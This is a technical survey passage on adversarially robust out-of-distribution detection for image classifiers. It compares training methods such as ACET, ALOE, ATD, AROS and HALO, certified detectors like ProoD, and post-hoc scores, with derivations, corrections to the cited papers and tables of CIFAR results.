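$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACET}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb E_{x' \sim \mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} \mathrm{CE}(p(x'+\delta), \mathcal U)\Big]$$

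where $\mathrm{CE}(p, \mathcal U) = -\frac1K \sum_c \log p_c$ is the cross-entropy to a uniform label. This is outlier exposure with an attack on each outlier. PGD moves the output as far from uniform as it can, and the network learns to stay near uniform anyway.

A limit on this cross-entropy also limits the confidence. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is at least $\log 10 = 2.30$, and any output with a confidence above 0.5 has a cross-entropy above 2.67. So if no allowed perturbation can push an outlier's cross-entropy above 2.67, none can push its confidence above 0.5.

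The converse doesn't hold, which makes the attack somewhat wasteful. If one class has a probability of one in a million and the other nine are equal, the cross-entropy is 3.36 although the confidence is only 0.11. The training attack ranks this harmless output above one with a confidence of 0.5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a different version of ACET, in which the attack maximises the logarithm of the confidence and the outliers are noise images. That version targets MSP directly, so it is worth checking which one an implementation uses.

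ATOM, the method with an extra class, selects informative outliers from a large auxiliary set ("outlier mining") and attacks some of them to move them closer to the detector's decision boundary. The training attack therefore targets the same probability that the detector uses. Ideally, on clean data, this probability is equivalent to $s_1$.

Neither method attacks ID images during training. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested ATOM with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and an attack budget of 8/255. Its AUROC was 92.5% on clean images and 72.8% under OOD→ID attacks, but only 8.9% under ID→OOD attacks, so a score well matched to the training did not help against attacks that the training had left out.

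### Attacking both sides

ALOE adds the missing attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, combine standard adversarial training on ID images with the outlier term of ACET:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ALOE}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} \mathrm{CE}(p(x+\delta), y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb E_{x' \sim \mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} \mathrm{CE}(p(x'+\delta), \mathcal U)\Big]$$

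The detector uses MSP or ODIN, a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs each test input before scoring it.

The attack on ID images targets the classifier, while an attack on the detector would try to make the output uniform. For example, the first attack can make the classifier confidently label a cat as a dog. This greatly raises the classification loss, but the detector still accepts the image because the confidence stays high.

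The classification attack still protects MSP, because the confidence can't be lower than the probability of the correct class. If the worst classification loss of an ID image within the budget is 0.51, the probability of the correct class is at least $e^{-0.51} = 0.60$, and so is the confidence. If the worst cross-entropy of an outlier is 2.67, its confidence is at most 0.5, so even a two-sided attack can't reverse their order.

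In practice, training may not get the worst-case losses that low. Chen and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 for their attacks on existing detectors, and ALOE greatly improved robustness in their experiments. It also did better than two simpler variants that used attacked ID images, one with no outliers and the other with clean outliers. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested ALOE at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AUROC with MSP fell from 84.3% on clean images to 28.7% under a two-sided attack.

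RATIO uses the same objective with an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. This lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. For example, changing a single colour value by 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1, uses up an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 but far exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). A model that is robust under one budget may therefore not be robust under the other.

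### Training a separate detector on robust features

To build ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues first train a robust classifier and remove its last layer, which leaves a network that turns an image $x$ into features $z(x)$. A generator $G$ then learns to produce fake feature vectors from random noise $u$, and the discriminator $D$ learns to separate ID features from both real and fake outliers. Written as a loss to minimise, the discriminator's objective is

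$$\mathcal L_D = \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} -\log D(z(x+\delta))\Big] + a\, \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} -\log\big(1-D(z(x'+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-a)\, \mathbb E_u\big[-\log(1-D(G(u)))\big]$$

The weight $a$, which was 0.5 in the experiments, splits the outlier part of the loss between real and generated outliers. The attack lowers $D$ for ID images and raises it for real outliers, just as an attacker would against the finished detector. ATD does not attack the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and attacking its output lowered the AUROC.

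Without attacks, the ideal $D$ would be $s_1$ in feature space, with the mixture of real outlier features and generated features as the outlier distribution. Even if the generator copied the ID features perfectly, the ideal $D$ would still increase with the ratio of ID feature density to real outlier feature density.

Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from its features. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, two-sided AUROC was 69.3%. It fell to 51.1% when the discriminator was trained without attacks, and to 2.9% when the features came from an ordinary classifier. The ordinary features also reduced clean AUROC from 94.3% to 70.6%, so the discriminator seems to have had trouble learning from them at all.

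AROS also puts a binary detector on robust features, but it needs no auxiliary images. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) builds it in three steps.

1. They train a classifier on attacked ID images and keep the part that computes the features.
2. They fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and sample from its low-density regions, which gives fake OOD features.
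3. They train a further network to separate real ID features from fake OOD ones, while making it resist small changes in the features.

The network in step 3 is a neural ordinary differential equation. It takes a feature vector as the starting point $z(0)$, moves it according to $dz/dt = h(z)$, and outputs the end point $z(T)$. An equilibrium is a point that doesn't move because $h(z)=0$ there. Points that start near a stable equilibrium stay near it, and under the conditions that AROS is meant to meet, they also flow back to it. For example, with $h(z) = -2z$, a perturbation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.07 after one unit of time, while with $h(z) = 2z$ it grows to 3.69.

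In several dimensions, the behaviour near an equilibrium depends on the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $h$. Nearby points flow back if every diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the rest of its row combined. The loss encourages this:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AROS}} = \mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(B(z(T)), t\big) + \gamma_1 \|h(z)\|_2 + \gamma_2\, e^{\sum_i J_{ii}} + \gamma_3\, e^{\sum_i \left(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|\right)}\Big]$$

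Here $t$ labels the features as ID or fake OOD, and $B$ is a final two-class layer whose orthogonal weights keep the two kinds of equilibrium apart. The $\gamma_1$ term moves the starting points towards equilibria, the $\gamma_2$ term makes the diagonal entries negative, and the $\gamma_3$ term makes them dominate their rows. Mirzaei and Mathis print a minus sign in the exponent of the $\gamma_2$ term. The formula above has a plus sign instead, because a minus sign would push the diagonal entries upwards and contradict their stability condition.

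The score is the probability that $B$ gives to the OOD class, and its clean ideal is again a form of $s_1$, relative to the fake features. No attack targets this score during training. The robust features and the stability terms protect it indirectly. In an ablation with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the full method reached a two-sided AUROC of 80.1%. The AUROC was 56.7% without robust training of the feature network and 17.6% with plain cross-entropy in place of the full loss.

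The stability theorem does not guarantee that the trained detector is stable, because the loss encourages the theorem's conditions without enforcing them. The loss sums over the rows of $J$, so one strongly dominant row can offset another that violates the condition. The theorem also applies only to points close to an equilibrium, and the loss does not limit how far an attacked image can move the features.

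### An energy attack inside a softmax loss

Adversarial outlier exposure, the method of Botschen and colleagues, attacks outliers through their energy. (Its abbreviation, AOE, also stands for the simpler ALOE variant with clean outliers and for an unrelated method that recalibrates outlier labels.) The attack takes a single step that lowers an outlier's energy, and therefore its energy score:

$$\hat x = x' - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x')\big)$$

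The altered outlier then goes into the ordinary outlier exposure loss, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. In terms of the logits this is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p, \mathcal U) = \log \sum_{c=1}^K e^{f_c} - \frac1K\sum_{c=1}^K f_c$$

Botschen and colleagues print the negative of this expression. Minimising the printed version would make the network more confident on outliers, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

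The attack and the loss do not control the same quantity. Since $E = -\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$, the formula rearranges to

$$-E(x) = \mathrm{CE}(p(x), \mathcal U) + \bar f(x)$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean logit. The attack can succeed by raising either term on the right, but training penalises only the first. For the logits $(4, 1, 0)$, negative energy is 4.07, which consists of a cross-entropy of 2.40 and a mean logit of 1.67. If an attack adds 3 to every logit, negative energy rises to 7.07 while the loss stays at 2.40, so the network has no direct incentive to undo the change.

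Yet the energy score worked well on these networks. Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned networks with about 10,000 generated images as outliers and measured clean detection on eight OOD datasets. The figures are AUROC percentages.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 94.7 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
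| Adversarial outlier exposure | 95.1 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

The energy attack improved the energy score more than MSP, although the loss does not constrain the mean logit. Random noise gave most of the same improvement, especially on CIFAR-10, so more varied outliers may account for much of the gain.

Under a one-step attack on outliers, AUROC fell much more slowly for these networks with the energy score than for networks trained with ordinary outlier exposure. This robustness result is harder to interpret because the attack raised the cross-entropy to uniform instead of raising negative energy, so it was not designed to exploit the mean logit. An attack on the energy itself might do more damage. Botschen and colleagues also found that attacking ID images during training made detection significantly worse, so they left those images unaltered, and the method has no direct defence against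 ID→OOD attacks.

### HALO: TRADES rewritten for a detector

HALO starts from the theory behind TRADES. For a classifier $f$ with two classes, $Y = 1$ and $Y = -1$, the sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. The classifier fails under attack if it is wrong on the clean input, or if it is right but an attacker can push the input across the decision boundary. The theory of TRADES suggests minimising one term for each kind of failure:

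$$\phi\big(f(x)\,Y\big) + \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\kappa\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a decreasing loss such as $\phi(a) = e^{-a}$, and $\kappa$ balances the two terms. The left term is small when the prediction has the correct sign, and the right term is small when the clean and attacked outputs have the same sign.

A detector is also a two-class classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace $f(x)$ with $s(x) - \tau$, the score minus its threshold, and $Y$ with a label that is 1 for OOD and $-1$ for ID. They then choose entropy as the score, $s(x) = H(p(x))$, so that the classifier and the detector are the same network. For an outlier, the left term becomes

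$$\phi\big(H(p(x')) - \tau\big) = e^{\tau - H(p(x'))}$$

which is smallest when the entropy is highest. As in outlier exposure, raising the entropy is the same as lowering the divergence from uniform. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, \mathcal U) = \sum_{c=1}^K p_c \log\frac{p_c}{1/K} = \log K \sum_{c=1}^K p_c + \sum_{c=1}^K p_c\log p_c = \log K - H(p)$$

HALO therefore uses $\mathrm{KL}(p(x'), \mathcal U)$ as its clean outlier term. The proof shows that both expressions have the same optimum at each input, but they weight inputs differently before training reaches it. An outlier with zero entropy has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the exponential loss of one with an entropy of 2, and the same change in entropy changes its loss by 7.4 times as much. The KL term weights changes in entropy equally at every input. Since the divergence runs from $p$ to $\mathcal U$, the formula for $s_3$ wouldn't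 apply to HALO even without an attacker.

Ideally, the stability term would keep the entropy on the same side of the threshold under attack. HALO instead uses $\mathrm{KL}(p(x), p(x+\delta))$, as TRADES does in practice, which is stricter than necessary. If an attack changes an output of $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, the entropy is the same but the KL divergence is 1.76. This strictness is useful for an ID image, since the predicted label has changed, but for an outlier the label doesn't matter, so the term penalizes a harmless change. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the substitute works well, and it lets them use the same stability term for ID images and outliers.

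For ID images, HALO keeps the usual cross-entropy and adds no separate detection term, because cross-entropy already lowers the entropy there. It does add a helper term from HAT, an earlier method for robust classification. Robust training tends to make a network insensitive to changes well beyond the budget, which lowers clean accuracy. To counter this, the helper term doubles the perturbation $\delta$ found by the attack and gives the resulting image $\tilde x = x + 2\delta$ the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary, non-robust network assigns to $x+\delta$. For example, if the ordinary network classifies a slightly altered cat image as a dog, HALO learns to classify the image as a dog when the alteration is doubled. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect better accuracy to improve detection too, because earlier work found a close correlation between the two.

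The complete loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{HALO}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\big] + \eta\, \mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(x')\big]$$

$$\ell_{\text{ID}} = \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta_1 \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(p(\tilde x), \tilde y)$$

$$\ell_{\text{OE}} = \mathrm{KL}(p(x'), \mathcal U) + \beta_2 \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'), p(x'+\delta)\big)$$

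The default weights are $\eta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 3$. The detector can use any entropy-based score and defaults to GEN.

If the clean outputs are ideal, HALO's attacks are the same as ALOE's. For an ID image with all its probability on the correct class, $\mathrm{KL}(p(x), p(x+\delta))$ equals the classification loss at $x+\delta$. For an outlier with a uniform output, the divergence equals the cross-entropy to uniform minus $\log K$. The methods differ because real clean outputs are not ideal. ALOE compares the attacked output with a fixed label, whereas HALO compares it with the network's own clean output and trains the clean output separately.

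### Why the stability term protects softmax scores

Lyons Keenan and colleagues justify the KL term informally, by noting that two outputs become more alike, and so closer in entropy, as their divergence approaches zero. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality puts a number on this. The derivation that follows is made here and is not theirs. For a clean output $p$ and an attacked output $q$,

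$$\frac12\sum_{c=1}^K |p_c - q_c| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}$$

The left side is the total amount of probability that the attack moves between classes. No single class can gain or lose more than this amount, and neither can the largest probability:

$$\big|\max_c p_c - \max_c q_c\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}$$

If the worst KL within the budget is 0.02, the confidence can change by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. An ID image with a confidence of 0.8 then keeps at least 0.7, and an outlier with a confidence of 0.5 reaches at most 0.6, so a two-sided attack can't reverse their order. This bound guarantees the order only when the clean confidences differ by more than 0.2.

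Other softmax scores get weaker protection. For entropy, the Fannes–Audenaert inequality gives the corresponding bound. With ten classes and a KL of 0.02, entropy can change by at most 0.55, about a quarter of its full range. GEN can change more because it magnifies small departures from certainty. With two classes and $\gamma = 0.1$ in the GEN formula, changing $(0.9999, 0.0001)$ to $(0.99, 0.01)$ gives a KL of only 0.0095 but shifts GEN by more than a quarter of its range, compared with 8% for entropy. The same sensitivity may help GEN separate ID images from outliers, so this doesn't make it a worse score.

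The argument doesn't cover energy or feature distances, which can change while the softmax output stays the same.

A score without a bound can still be fairly robust in practice. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested networks trained with HAT, which uses the same KL term on ID images but no outliers. On CIFAR-10, a two-sided attack lowered AUROC by 44.5 points with MSP (from 77.0% to 32.5%) and by 42.0 points with the Mahalanobis score (from 78.9% to 36.9%). On CIFAR-100, the drops were 43.6 points with MSP and 44.7 with the Mahalanobis score. Overall, MSP was no more robust than the Mahalanobis score even though only MSP has a bound, perhaps because training that stabilises the output also stabilises most of the features behind it. But the attacks took only ten steps, and stronger ones might reveal a difference between the scores.

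The bound also does not certify robustness. PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst KL, so if it finds a KL of 0.02, another perturbation within the budget could produce a larger one. The training loss is an average, so it can be small even when some images have a large KL. A small KL on the training outliers also does not ensure a small KL on new ones.

### What each stability term defends

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the two stability terms separately in an experiment where each input was a point in the plane. Each of the two ID classes filled a square near the centre, and the outliers filled two squares, at the upper left and lower right. The attacker could move a point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 1,000 random points from each distribution, using four versions of the loss and no helper term. The detector used MSP.

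| Training | ID→OOD attack | OOD→ID attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure only | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| With the stability term on ID data | defended | vulnerable |
| With the stability term on outliers | vulnerable | defended |
| With both stability terms | defended | defended |

Outlier exposure alone was perfect on clean points, but an attacker could push some points across both the class boundary and the detection boundary. Each stability term defended only the kind of data it applied to. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that robust training for classification is not enough for robust detection, and that training needs to include attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

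With MSP, the version with both terms can't be strictly perfect under attack, though they describe it that way. One class occupies heights from 1.5 to 4.5 and the other from $-4.5$ to $-1.5$, so an attacker can move points of either class to height zero, where the two reachable areas touch. A two-class network has to change its prediction near there, and its confidence passes through 0.5 when it does. The detector therefore rejects a thin band of attacked ID points. A discriminator or an extra class wouldn't have this problem, because neither has to give an uncertain score at a boundary between two ID classes.

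The experiment is also easier than real detection, since the test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers. On photographs, the effects of the two terms are much harder to separate. Changing the weights from $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 2$ to $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 5$ lowered average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 77.99% to 77.60% under ID→OOD attacks and raised it from 80.42% to 80.73% under OOD→ID attacks. These changes are in the expected directions but tiny, and more extreme weights made both kinds of robustness worse. In a two-dimensional example by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, attacking only the outliers tightened the boundary around the ID data. This helped slightly against OOD→ID attacks but could weaken the defence against ID→OOD attacks, which also suggests a conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

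The next table gives the training attack and the score for each method.

| Method | Attacks ID images | Attacks outliers | Target of the training attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | no | yes | cross-entropy to uniform, or confidence | MSP |
| ATOM | no | some | extra-class probability | extra class |
| ALOE | yes | yes | classification loss (ID), cross-entropy to uniform (outliers) | MSP or ODIN |
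| RATIO | yes | yes | as ALOE, with an $\ell_2$ budget | MSP |
| ATD | yes | real ones only | discriminator output | discriminator |
| AROS | yes, for the feature network | no | classification loss | OOD probability from the binary layer |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | no | yes | energy | MSP or energy |
| HALO | yes | yes | KL between clean and attacked output | GEN or another entropy-based score |

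During training, ATOM and ATD attack the same score that the detector uses. In ALOE, RATIO and HALO, the attack targets a related quantity that limits MSP. Training is least closely tied to the detection score in AROS, where no training attack passes through the final detector, and in adversarial outlier exposure with the energy score, where the loss does not fully constrain the energy.

### Certified detection

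A certificate is a proven limit on what any attack within the budget can do to a given input. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, obtain one by combining an ordinary classifier with a discriminator that is simple enough to certify. Their method, ProoD, computes the probability of class $y$ as

$$\hat p(y|x) = \hat p(y|x,i)\,\hat p(i|x) + \frac1K\big(1-\hat p(i|x)\big)$$

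where $\hat p(y|x,i)$ comes from the classifier and $\hat p(i|x)$ from the discriminator. This has the same form as the ideal output of outlier exposure, so the confidence estimates $s_3$. But here the formula is part of the network, and the network doesn't have to learn it.

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, whatever an attacker does to it. The confidence of the combined model therefore has an upper limit that depends only on the discriminator:

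$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_y\, \hat p(y|x+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\hat p(i|x+\delta) + \frac1K$$

With ten classes, if no perturbation can raise the discriminator's output above 0.2, the confidence can't exceed $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$. The same certificate covers entropy, because entropy is at least minus the logarithm of the confidence. Here, entropy stays above 1.27, out of a maximum of 2.30. The energy of the classifier's logits has no such limit.

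Meinke and colleagues bound the discriminator with interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits on the value of every unit in the network. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The unit's value is at most $2(0.6) - 0.2 = 1.0$ and at least $2(0.4) - 0.4 = 0.4$. These limits are then used to compute the limits for the next layer, and so on to the output. They always contain the true worst case, but they get loose in deep networks because units in the same layer rarely all reach their extremes together.

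The discriminator's output is $\hat p(i|x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, and its training loss is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big)\Big] + \mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\bar g(x')}\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar g(x')$ is the upper limit on $g$ over all allowed perturbations of the outlier. PGD would give a value that the true maximum might exceed, whereas $\bar g$ is at least as large as the true maximum. Meinke and colleagues then fix the discriminator and train the classifier with clean outlier exposure on the combined output. On clean outliers the classifier is already unsure. If an attacker makes it confident, the discriminator still limits the combined confidence.

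The constant $\Delta$, which is added to $g$, controls the trade-off between clean detection and the guarantee. A larger $\Delta$ raises $\hat p(i|x)$ everywhere, which amounts to assuming that outliers are rarer. With ten classes, if the upper limit on $g$ for some outlier is $-2$, the confidence can't exceed 0.21. Adding $\Delta = 3$ raises this confidence limit to 0.76, a much weaker guarantee. Meinke and colleagues choose $\Delta$ by testing on the training outliers. They don't learn it during training, because that would make $\Delta$ large, which would raise confidence on ID images but remove the guarantee.

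Certifying only the discriminator also lets ProoD use a classifier with any architecture. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) applied interval bounds to the whole classifier, which had to be shallow to keep the bounds tight. According to Meinke and colleagues, that classifier reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProoD needs a bound on the discriminator's single output instead of on the differences between all pairs of logits.

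The guarantee covers only OOD→ID attacks. Meinke and colleagues leave out attacks on ID images because robustness to them reduces clean accuracy, and because they think some perturbed ID images are so unusual that a detector should arguably reject them. An attacker can therefore still get an ID image rejected by lowering the discriminator's output on it.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection within an $\ell_2$ budget for any architecture, with no additional training. The method adds random noise to an input many times, uses a diffusion model to remove much of the noise so that an ordinary classifier can still recognise the image, and averages the classifier's outputs. This average changes only slowly as the input changes, so it is possible to prove a limit on how far a perturbation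 within the budget can move it. The certificate applies to the smoothed score, so a detector has to use that score instead of the original network's output.

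## Choosing or strengthening the score once the model is trained

The detection score can still be chosen after training, because post-hoc scores need no change to the weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared seven scores on a single HALO network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC percentages, averaged over the six OOD datasets that OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, pairs with CIFAR-10. In this section a higher score means "more ID", so the energy score is negative energy, $-E(x)$.

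| Score | Computed from | Clean | ID→OOD attack | OOD→ID attack | Two-sided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMDS | features | 83.23 | 69.65 | 74.39 | 59.61 |
| SHE | features | 85.79 | 74.49 | 74.98 | 60.80 |
| MSP | softmax output | 89.87 | 76.80 | 78.52 | 61.82 |
| ODIN | softmax output | 90.54 | 77.72 | 79.17 | 62.42 |
| OpenMax | extended softmax | 90.64 | 77.97 | 79.48 | 62.49 |
| Energy | logits | 91.12 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |
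| GEN | softmax output | 91.13 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |

OpenMax adds to the softmax an estimate of the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class.

The best and worst scores are 7.9 points apart on clean images but only 3.05 points apart under a two-sided attack. Part of this narrowing may be due to the attack, which pushed the softmax output towards or away from uniform for every score, even though RMDS doesn't use that output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that testing with such an attack can overestimate robustness, and a direct attack on the feature distances would probably lower the RMDS figure.

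The small gaps near the bottom of the table mean little. In the main comparison of methods, HALO with GEN averages 61.82% under a two-sided attack, compared with 62.66% in the table above. The clean averages agree, so the network was probably the same. The higher figure falls between the results for five-step and ten-step attacks, which suggests that the comparison of scores used a slightly weaker attack. A detail of the evaluation can therefore change the average by 0.84 points, which is also the gap between MSP and GEN.

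The clean results for the two feature scores are harder to dismiss. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that RMDS and SHE do better than MSP on standard networks but are 6.6 and 4.1 points worse here. The researchers tentatively suggest that robust and standard networks may differ in some internal structure that these scores need. Another possible explanation is outlier exposure, because HALO trains the network to give outliers an uncertain softmax output, which helps MSP directly and feature distances only indirectly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with HAT, which uses no outliers, and the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than MSP on clean images, but a comparison on one network can't separate the two explanations.

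Feature scores also differ in how well they work on a robust network. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared standard CIFAR-10 networks with one that is robust to common corruptions such as noise and blur. On the robust network, average clean AUROC was lower for the Mahalanobis score (74.92% against 87.88%) but higher for KNN (93.27% against 92.19%), which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. RMDS also still outperformed MSP on a robust CIFAR-100 network. These results don't contradict the HALO comparison, because robustness to corruptions is different from robustness to attacks, but they are a reason not to rule out every feature score on a robust network.

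### Why energy does as well as GEN

Energy and GEN differ by at most 0.01 points in every column of the table. This looks surprising because HALO's loss depends only on softmax outputs, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. For example, the logits $(4, -2, -2)$ and $(9, 3, 3)$ have the same softmax output but negative energies of 4.005 and 9.005. If the logits could drift between such values during training, energy would be partly arbitrary.

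Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, prevents this drift. The derivation below is original to this report and does not come from the HALO paper.

Let $\ell$ be a loss that depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same number $t$ to every logit doesn't change $\ell$, so its derivative with respect to $t$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c=1}^K \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_c} = 0$$

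The last layer computes $f_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$, where $w_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$. The gradient for $w_c$ is $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_c} z$, and these gradients also sum to zero over the classes. Now let $w_+ = \sum_c w_c$ be the summed weights, $r$ the learning rate and $\omega$ the strength of weight decay. In a step of gradient descent the gradients cancel and only the decay is left:

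$$w_+ \leftarrow w_+ - r\,\Big(\sum_{c=1}^K \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} + \omega\, w_+\Big) = (1 - r\omega)\, w_+$$

The summed biases $b_+$ shrink in the same way. The mean logit is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{w_+^\top z + b_+}{K}$$

so it tends to zero for every input, whether ID or OOD, clean or attacked, as long as the features don't grow without limit. The argument also covers HALO's stability terms. They compare two softmax outputs, and adding a constant to the logits behind either one changes nothing.

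HALO's training settings are strong enough for this to matter. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of up to 0.21, with a momentum of 0.9 that makes the effective steps about ten times larger. Fifty epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 come to about 19,500 steps. If the learning rate averaged 0.1, the summed weights would shrink by a factor of $e^{0.0005 \times 0.1 \times 10 \times 19500} = e^{9.75}$, or about 17,000.

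The previous section split negative energy into the cross-entropy to uniform and the mean logit. When the mean logit vanishes, only the first part is left:

$$-E(x) \approx \mathrm{CE}(p(x), \mathcal U)$$

Energy then depends only on the softmax output. Like GEN, it is sensitive to very small probabilities. For small $\gamma$, $p^\gamma(1-p)^\gamma$ is close to $1 + \gamma\log p + \gamma\log(1-p)$, so GEN computed over all $K$ classes ranks inputs approximately by

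$$K\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \mathcal U) - \sum_{c=1}^K \log(1-p_c)$$

Both terms are large when one class dominates. This approximation is rough for tiny probabilities at $\gamma = 0.1$. It makes a near-tie plausible but does not prove one.

Two scores with nearly the same AUROC can still perform differently at a particular threshold. On the standard CIFAR-10 networks of Chen and colleagues, energy and GEN had AUROCs of 90.00% and 90.30% but FPR95s of 48.24% and 41.04%.

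The vanishing mean logit also helps explain two earlier results. Energy can work on networks trained only with cross-entropy because weight decay fixes the overall level of the logits. The two photographs in the first section fit this account. With a mean logit of zero and equal logits for the other nine classes, their energies of $-11.19$ and $-7.11$ correspond to confidences of 0.99996 and 0.997, close to the reported 1.0 and 0.99. If the networks in adversarial outlier exposure also had a mean logit near zero, the energy attack could succeed only by raising the cross-entropy to uniform, which training penalises.

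The stability guarantee for MSP still doesn't carry over to energy. Changing the softmax output from $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ to $(0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001)$ gives a KL divergence of only 0.04 and leaves the confidence unchanged, but it raises the cross-entropy to uniform from 3.08 to 4.38.

The argument needs several conditions, and it fails when any of them is missing:

- The loss must depend only on softmax outputs. Energy-margin training breaks this condition on purpose, and the ideal energy then contains what the network learned from the outliers. A separate yes-or-no loss for each class breaks it too.
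- The last layer must be linear, with weight decay on both its weights and its biases. Without decay, the summed weights keep their random initial values.
- The optimizer must scale the gradients of all classes equally. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the gradients no longer cancel.
- Training must last long enough. A short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate barely changes a mean logit that was already there.

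You can easily check a finished network without knowing any of this by computing the mean logit for a few hundred ID images and outliers and comparing its spread with that of the energy. If the mean logit hardly varies, energy is effectively a softmax score.

### PRO: the lowest score nearby

Robustness can also come from the way a detector computes its score. Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection, or PRO, is a method by Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed ALOE. They observed that small changes to an image tend to lower a network's confidence more on outliers than on ID images. PRO therefore replaces a base score $g$ with the lowest value it can find near the input:

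$$g^\star(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

The search works like a short PGD attack that the detector runs on its own input.

1. Compute the base score of the image and the gradient of that score.
2. Change every pixel value by a small step in the direction that should lower the score.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and record each score, including the one for the original image.
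4. Return the lowest recorded score.

PRO uses the lowest score found during the search because a step can overshoot and raise the score. Suppose an ID image has confidences of 0.97, 0.965 and 0.96 during the search, and an outlier has 0.98, 0.91 and 0.93. MSP compares the first values, 0.97 and 0.98, and ranks the outlier as more ID. PRO compares the lowest values, 0.96 and 0.91, and ranks the pair correctly. ODIN instead changes the input to increase confidence, which Chen and colleagues argue makes outliers that resemble the ID data look even more familiar.

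The search covers a very small neighbourhood. An example setting for GEN on CIFAR-10 uses five steps of 0.001 on normalised images, which together change a pixel by about a third of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change it by up to 8 units.

Chen and colleagues expect PRO to work best on adversarially trained networks. As with ALOE, training on attacked ID images limits how far an attack can lower the network's confidence in them. PRO's search should therefore leave ID scores fairly high, but this training does not keep outlier scores stable.

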